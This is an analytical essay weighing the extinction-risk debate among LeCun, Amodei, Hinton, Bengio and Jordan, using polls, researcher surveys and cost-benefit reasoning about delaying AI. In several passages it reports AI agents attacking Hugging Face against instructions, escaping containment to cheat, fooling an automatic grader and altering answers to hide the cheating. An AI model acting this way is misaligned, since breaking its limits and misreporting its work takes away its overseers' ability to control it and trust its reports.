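The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A strong motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, which returns the reader to 50%. The motive doesn't push the estimate below 50%, so "he profits from saying it" is never by itself a reason to think the danger is unreal. The same applies to reassurances from people who profit from giving them.

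Amodei's botnet forecast depends partly on his judgement of models and research that outsiders can't see, so his interests are a good reason to discount it. They are also a good reason to discount Anthropic's figures on how much Claude speeds up the company's research. The attack on Hugging Face is different, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all published accounts of it, and it would have happened even if Amodei had never founded a company.

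LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is mathematical, and its weaknesses are unrelated to AMI's investors. His colleagues have published their robots' success rates, which other researchers can try to reproduce. But when he says that engineers will write adequate guardrails for machines that nobody has built, people have to rely on his judgement, and with a billion dollars at stake, he has a financial reason to be optimistic.

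Many people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but the company attracts people who already hold that view, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Similarly, AMI's researchers presumably agree that world models are the future because AMI attracts people who already think so.

### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it wasn't enough to make him delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in the company's way. A month later, the leaked bill came close to confirming this prediction.

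Karpf overstates part of the case. He says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei had asked in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block models. In November, Amodei warned that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Not all of his proposals clearly benefit Anthropic, either. A waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next would most hinder the company with the best models for that work, which may be Anthropic.

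Karpf's more practical worry is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that evaluators paid properly by Anthropic's backers will depend on those backers. Government inspectors face the same temptation to join the company, but they have legal powers, and their agency remains when they leave. Karpf would rather see government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

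His main point holds even if all of Amodei's warnings are correct. An honest person with a fortune at stake will tend to find reasons why the safe course is also the profitable one, so someone else should decide how fast the industry may go. That rules out LeCun too, since he argues against a slowdown and trusts engineers to install the safeguards, which would leave the people who sell AI to decide when it is safe enough.

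## Do warnings of extinction harm the public?

LeCun is right that people are afraid, and warnings of extinction probably distress some people. But the surveys don't show that the warnings are the main cause of public fear or that the fear does more harm than good. LeCun assumes both when he calls the warnings "incredibly destructive for everybody".

### How afraid are people?

In three of four recent polls, most Americans said that AI might destroy humanity, but the figures range from 27% to 73% depending on the question. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lowest comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a 2025 Yahoo News survey, and Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization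 On AI Regulations* (2026) quotes results from a Politico poll.

| Poll | Date | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
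| Politico | September 2026 | More than 2,000 US adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see a real possibility |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, including 38% very concerned |

Questions about concern tend to produce high figures because people can worry about a terrible outcome even if they think it very unlikely. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both figures come from questions about likelihood. The pollsters questioned different groups about eight months apart, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final than "go extinct". But when an opinion varies this much between polls, most people probably haven't thought hard about it.

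Few people seem to let the belief affect their priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than among voters in general. LeCun's description of the public as "scared shitless" doesn't fit most of these people. But the poll is older than the Hugging Face attack, and some of them may have become more worried since.

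Many people also fear something other than a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In March, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. About twice as many were concerned about the effect of technology on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

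### Did the warnings cause the fear?

Within a week in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread worldwide, and Amodei published his essay. This allows a rough test, because if such warnings have a large effect on how people feel about AI, opinion should have changed between the spring and the end of that month.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise between March and late September. It was 55% in March and 53% in late September. This is the only question that the same pollster is known to have asked both times. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Americans had therefore turned against AI before the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay.

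That question was about daily life, however, so fear of extinction could have grown without changing the answers. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, suggests that concern was growing. Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to Amodei's warning about rogue agents, because it came soon after they had been in the news, and the attack itself would have alarmed some people.

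Prominent people had been issuing these warnings since at least 2023, so LeCun could also say that September is the wrong period to examine. The longer record doesn't support his theory either. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The warnings continued while attitudes improved, so something else must also affect attitudes.

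Politics may help explain the change in public concern. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could hear the same warnings, but conservatives may have discounted them because the Trump administration did, or liberals may have become more suspicious of technology companies for reasons unrelated to the warnings. However, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that demographic factors explained only 8% of the variation in it.

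Fear of unemployment also contributes to public concern about AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, connect the growing concern among young adults with worry about losing jobs. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. Amodei may have contributed to this fear with his forecast about entry-level office jobs, but he could withdraw that forecast and still warn of extinction, or the reverse.

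MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI worried that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024. Perhaps these people had read more warnings, as LeCun would expect. They might also have understood the technology better, or worried first and read about it afterwards. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

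### Are young people becoming depressed?

LeCun's claim about teenagers was more modest than his October language. He told Axios in May only that "a small proportion of high school students" were depressed by what they had read about AI. That is quite likely true, because there are millions of high school students and almost any frightening news will deeply upset some of them. It is harder to know how many were affected this way and whether they would have been depressed anyway.

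The closest figures come from a Gallup poll that Angelo describes. Among Americans aged 14 to 29, 31% were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year before. The increase is large, but the poll combines two emotions, and anger at a company for replacing its junior staff isn't anxiety. Anxiety about AI is also different from depression, an illness that doctors diagnose from symptoms such as lasting low mood and disturbed sleep.

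The poll also compares only two years, so it can't show what caused the change. Young people in 2026 had heard more warnings than in 2025, but they had also used AI more and seen more companies blame it for layoffs. Among teenagers who really are depressed, the depression may have come first, because unhappy people may be more inclined to read and believe predictions of doom. Angelo reported in May that no research was available on exactly how warnings of mass job losses affect high school students.

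Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which one randomly chosen group reads an extinction warning and another reads a neutral article about AI. They would measure everyone's mood that day and a month later. Because the groups were assigned at random, a lasting difference between them would be good evidence that the warning caused it. But the experiment would test only one article, and LeCun is complaining about years of headlines. Researchers would also have to think carefully before including anxious teenagers.

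LeCun also worries that exaggerated claims will lead people to make life-altering decisions, such as not going to college. Angelo cites a ZipRecruiter study in which new graduates were considering gig work, the trades or their own businesses instead of a full-time job. Yet 77% of the class of 2025 had found work within three months, up from 63.3% a year earlier. If graduates are giving up careers they could have had, frightening predictions may have harmed them. But those predictions were about jobs, so any harm they did is weak evidence that warnings of extinction harm the public.

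### Distress inside the laboratories

People who work on AI have given more direct testimony. According to the Financial Times report that Forlini cites, some staff at the leading laboratories and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC the people still at the companies were "genuinely frightened".

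"Some staff" could mean five people or five hundred, so this doesn't show how common such distress is, or whether it is more common than in other stressful jobs. It is also poor evidence for LeCun's complaint about chief executives, because researchers who test these systems don't depend on Amodei's essays for their view of the danger and would still be afraid if he stopped publishing. Fear can spread among colleagues, though, particularly in a company that recruits people who are already worried.

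LeCun thinks "paranoia" leads people to make poor decisions. Fear can do that, but the clearest bad decision of the summer came in July, when OpenAI resumed testing after its agents had already misbehaved, and more fear would have helped in that case.

### Is it bad marketing?

LeCun also complains that talk of AI killing everyone is terrible marketing. Many critics of the industry instead call such talk hype, because a product that could end the world must be powerful and so worth buying. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

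If LeCun is right that the warnings are bad marketing, then either those critics are wrong that executives issue them to boost sales, or the executives are badly misjudging their effect. His claim also makes the warnings more believable, because people rightly give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it, as when a tobacco company admits that cigarettes cause cancer.

The polls partly support him. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust doesn't necessarily drive customers away. Quinnipiac reported in March that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it got worse, and in the Yahoo News survey 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, as SmarterArticles notes.

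The companies' unpopularity is more likely to hurt them in politics. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Most companies would regard that as a public relations disaster, but Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing. In November, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger to get rules that suit him. That accusation is therefore compatible with LeCun's marketing claim, since a campaign can hurt sales and still help with lobbying.

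### Are the warnings worth their cost?

A tsunami siren terrifies everyone on the beach. Whether to sound it depends on how likely a wave is and whether the siren gives people time to reach higher ground. The fright is a real harm, and a needless one if there is no wave, but nobody would keep the siren silent just to avoid frightening people.

The same reasoning applies to Amodei. His warnings could justify a good deal of distress if they are well founded and help people to reduce the danger, but if they are baseless, even a few depressed teenagers are too many. LeCun believes they are baseless, and Axios reports that he called fears of extinction wrong as well as destructive. His argument about emotional harm assumes that the warnings are baseless, so it can't be used to show that they are.

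Some evidence suggests that concern is turning into pressure on governments. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most US voters wanted new regulations for AI. An AP-NORC poll the next day found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it, which is close to what Amodei proposes. If his warnings helped create this pressure, they must also have caused some of the fear.

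Public support weakens when slowing down has drawbacks. Goddard quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Landymore reports that 48% of respondents in the same poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause, including 58% of Kamala Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters.

LeCun has a good argument about how people give these warnings. A legislator who reads that AI agents broke into another company can vote for outside testing. A fifteen-year-old who reads that everyone may be dead by 2030 can't do much except worry, so the warning can be true and still do that reader no good. Amodei's September essay does fairly well by this standard, because it describes a particular danger and proposes steps against it. Coxon's post was far more frightening and suggested nothing that most of its readers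 could do.

Reassurance also has to be true and useful. LeCun's lack of worry may comfort an anxious student, and it should if he is right. But if he is wrong, that comfort will give people less reason to demand the safeguards he says AI needs.

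## How likely do other researchers think a catastrophe is, and how much certainty does action need?

LeCun puts the danger far lower than most researchers who have given an estimate. In a large 2024 survey, half the researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people. These figures are guesses, and nobody has shown how to calculate them. But a precaution against an unlikely danger can still be worth taking, depending on its drawbacks and how much it helps.

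### Hinton's argument and his number

LeCun's best-known opponent on this question is now probably Geoffrey Hinton, under whom he once worked in Toronto. In 2023, Hinton left his job as a vice president at Google and began warning about AI. Alpañés (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* that Hinton admits to some regret about his life's work.

Hinton's argument is about goals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Hinton thinks more intelligence might make people safer if their well-being were the system's main concern. At present, he says of AI systems,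 "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

The example partly supports LeCun, because the smarter machine avoids the stupid mistake. But a system can understand what people meant and still do something else, as many of OpenAI's agents did in July. Hinton also said the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader.

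Hinton wants to regulate AI, not stop it. He compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and he wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter on 13 October. The signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures. LeCun could sign that letter without changing his mind about extinction, since he blames leaky sandboxes for the summer's incidents.

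Hinton's estimate has varied more than his argument. He usually gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. In a 2025 interview he gave the same range for AI taking over, which people might survive, and called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable, that 1% would be silly and that nobody knew how to estimate it, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports. Six weeks later, the headline on Alpañés' interview quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". He had used a 10% figure in the Guardian the week before, so he may have meant a narrower danger or a shorter period.

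He has changed his timetable more clearly. He told the BBC that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come within 10.

### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio puts more weight on what AI agents have already done. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he said agents had escaped their containment to cheat, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating, all against instructions. He added that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

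OpenAI's and METR's reports support that description of the agents. Bengio had made a much larger claim a week earlier, when he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). One company lost control of some agents for less than two weeks, which is a good reason to doubt its safeguards but is little help in estimating the chance of extinction.

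Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Those controls work partly because inspectors can count missiles and track uranium. Nobody can count the copies of an AI model, although the chips that run it are easier to track.

In October Bengio wrote an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). In it he admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he couldn't keep it up after ChatGPT came out.

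LeCun might ask himself whether he is doing the same, since his opinions also let him continue work he loves. But Bengio's confession isn't evidence that LeCun is wrong, and Bengio now has an interest on the other side. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build trustworthy AI, and it has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Governments would have less reason to fund LawZero if they stopped believing in the danger.

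### Jordan's dissent

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at Inria, France's national computing research institute, holds a view much closer to LeCun's. He told Cerf in an October interview for Libération that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing science fiction, but thinks it does great harm when it dominates public debate.

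Jordan finds none of the steps in Hinton's argument credible. As Jordan describes it, Hinton believes that scientists have figured out how the brain works and that engineers can reproduce it in silicon. The engineers could then make any number of copies and combine what the copies learned, and the resulting exponential growth would lead to superintelligence.

Jordan is right that nobody understands the brain that well, but Hinton's carbon dioxide example doesn't require that understanding, because a machine could pursue a goal dangerously without resembling a brain. Copies of an AI model can already combine what they learn, at least on a small scale, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Exponential growth is a much bigger step, and Jordan has good reason to doubt it.

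Jordan blames the summer's incidents mainly on bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He accuses OpenAI of running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do anything. Like LeCun, he overlooks the agents' instructions, which prohibited the attack.

He dismisses the calls for a slowdown as "theater". He thinks the companies know they will keep going, want to control how governments regulate them, and would like an excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets. But his comparison with chemistry supports more regulation, because governments inspect chemical plants, and anyone who thinks AI companies are bad engineers has a good reason to want them inspected too.

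### What do surveys show?

Four famous men are a poor sample of a field with many thousands of researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, got survey responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted.

Answers depended on the wording. Researchers gave a median answer of 5% when asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but 10% when asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. These can't both be correct probabilities, because the second covers only one way the first could happen.

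AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?* (Llaneras, 2026) reports that half of the 1,580 researchers gave a probability of 10% or more for either extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the median was about 10%. Because the question combined the two outcomes, the result doesn't show how many of the researchers expected people to die.

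These surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe. The worry is common well beyond effective altruism, so LeCun can't easily attribute it to effective altruists with an agenda. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the researchers are right. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make somebody good at forecasting an event that has never happened, and researchers who read the same arguments don't reach their answers independently.

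The low response rate in 2023 could also have skewed the results. If a third of researchers were seriously worried, and they were twice as likely as the rest to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk, half the replies would come from worried researchers. If worried researchers were instead tired of the subject and less likely to reply, the survey would understate how many were worried.

Forecasters give lower figures. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimates a 0.6% chance that AI will cause human extinction or near-extinction before 2100. Llaneras notes that the same community still considers AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 30%, about level with nuclear war at 29% and ahead of biotechnology at 23%. Forecasters have more practice with probabilities than AI researchers do, but a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival would never be marked down, because nobody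 would be left to do it.

### How far apart are the estimates?

Llaneras reports that LeCun has said the risk from AI is smaller than the risk from an asteroid. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. LeCun probably meant only that the risk from AI is negligible.

Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. He was more cautious in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might advance more slowly than he imagined.

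| Who | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Reported in September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | Less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Metaculus community | Reported in September 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI before 2100 | 0.6% |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Half said 10% or more |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
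| Hinton | Several occasions | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades | Usually 10% to 20% |
| Bengio | 2023 | Catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go very badly | 25% |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions, but much of it is real disagreement. If LeCun's view amounts to a probability of 0.01%, for example, the 10% in the survey is a thousand times higher.

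In probability theory, a person should update an estimate by multiplying the old odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A probability of 0.01% means odds of 1 to 9,999, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which are 1,111 times higher. So to move from 0.01% to 10%, a person needs evidence that is about 1,100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

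One incident rarely provides anything like that. Suppose an attack like July's is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% should raise it to 0.02%, and someone who had put it at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Both would be reasoning correctly, which helps explain why the same attack could alarm Hinton and leave LeCun with "zero concerns".

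The same rule applies to reassurance. Anyone who starts at 10% needs equally strong evidence to get down to 0.01%, and the safety record of jet engines is not nearly strong enough evidence. LeCun therefore has to start with a low estimate, which he can do only if he is extremely confident in his reasoning about how AI works.

Suppose LeCun is 99% sure of that reasoning, and that the risk would be 10% if it were wrong. That possibility alone contributes 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, which is ten times his estimate of 0.01%. To justify his estimate, he would have to be at least 99.9% sure. LeCun could object that 10% is too high. If the figure were 1% instead, 99% confidence would be enough, though that is still a lot of confidence to have about machines that nobody has built.

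### When does delay pay?

Governments don't have to agree on the probability of disaster before they act. They need to know how much a precaution would reduce it. A delay is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the fall in the probability of disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster would cost $300 billion, the scale of damage Amodei fears from a botnet, and that a delay would cost $30 billion. The delay is then justified only if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 30/300, or ten percentage points. Lowering it from 15% to 4% would be enough, but lowering it to 6% would not. The required reduction is smaller if the disaster would cost more or the delay would cost less.

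| Loss from the disaster | Fall needed to justify a $30 billion delay | Fall needed to justify $100 million of outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 10 percentage points | 0.03 points |
| $3 trillion | 1 point | 0.003 points |
| $30 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.0003 points |

A delay can't reduce the risk by more than the risk itself. Someone who thinks a $300 billion disaster is only 5% likely can't justify the $30 billion delay, even if it would remove the danger completely. A high estimate isn't enough either, because the benefit depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. A person who expects a delay to reduce the risk from 20% to 19% has less reason to support it than someone who expects it to reduce the risk from 5% to 2%.

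A delay could also raise the probability of disaster if careful companies slow down and a careless one takes the lead. The size of the loss would then be a reason not to delay. The harm from a delay should also include lost benefits, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner.

Extinction would be such a large loss that the formula justifies almost anything. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, which is much less than the US government assumes when it assesses safety rules, the loss is $8,000 trillion. A $30 billion delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about four in a million. Even if that risk were only 0.01%, the delay would have to remove only about 4% of it.

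### Should a number without a mechanism drive policy?

LeCun's best reply is that a four-in-a-million chance of catastrophe shouldn't be enough to slow down an industry. If it were, anybody who can imagine an apocalypse could demand nearly anything. Other people can imagine an apocalypse caused by slowing down, such as a plague that only a more advanced AI could have stopped, and the formula gives no way to choose between the two if both probabilities are made up.

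Jensen Huang of Nvidia put this objection more bluntly in September. He told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, as Constantin reports. He also said that a claim doesn't become science just because a scientist makes it, according to the Korean news site NewsTomato.

Huang is right about the figure, and Hinton more or less agrees with him. But Hinton worked on neural networks for decades when few others would, and Nvidia made its fortune because they succeeded, so at least one of his predictions was right.

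Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after being told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Most passengers would indeed refuse, because they could easily wait for another bus. But a passenger having a heart attack might board anyway if the bus were going to the hospital. Amodei, who went into AI to speed up medical research, believes AI offers that kind of benefit. Bus companies can also estimate the probability of a crash from records of past crashes, but no such records exist for human extinction.

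A better answer to LeCun is that the warnings do come with a mechanism. Training for a score can teach agents to break rules, and an agent with a goal may have reasons to resist correction. OpenAI's agents have already broken rules. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which AI escapes human control for good and kills everyone.

It therefore makes sense to ask for a better-supported mechanism as precautions become more expensive. What happened in July is enough to justify outside testing and containment standards, because they need to reduce the risk of a botnet-sized disaster by only a small fraction of a percentage point to be worthwhile. A delay that costs tens of billions needs an explanation of how the extra time would make people safer, and by roughly how much. Amodei's explanation, that researchers would use the time to study how today's models misbehave, is plausible,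 but he didn't estimate in his September essay how much this would reduce the risk.

LeCun's asteroid comparison has to meet the same standard. Astronomers can say a catastrophic impact is unlikely because they have found nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids and calculated their orbits. LeCun has no comparable survey of the ways AI could go wrong.
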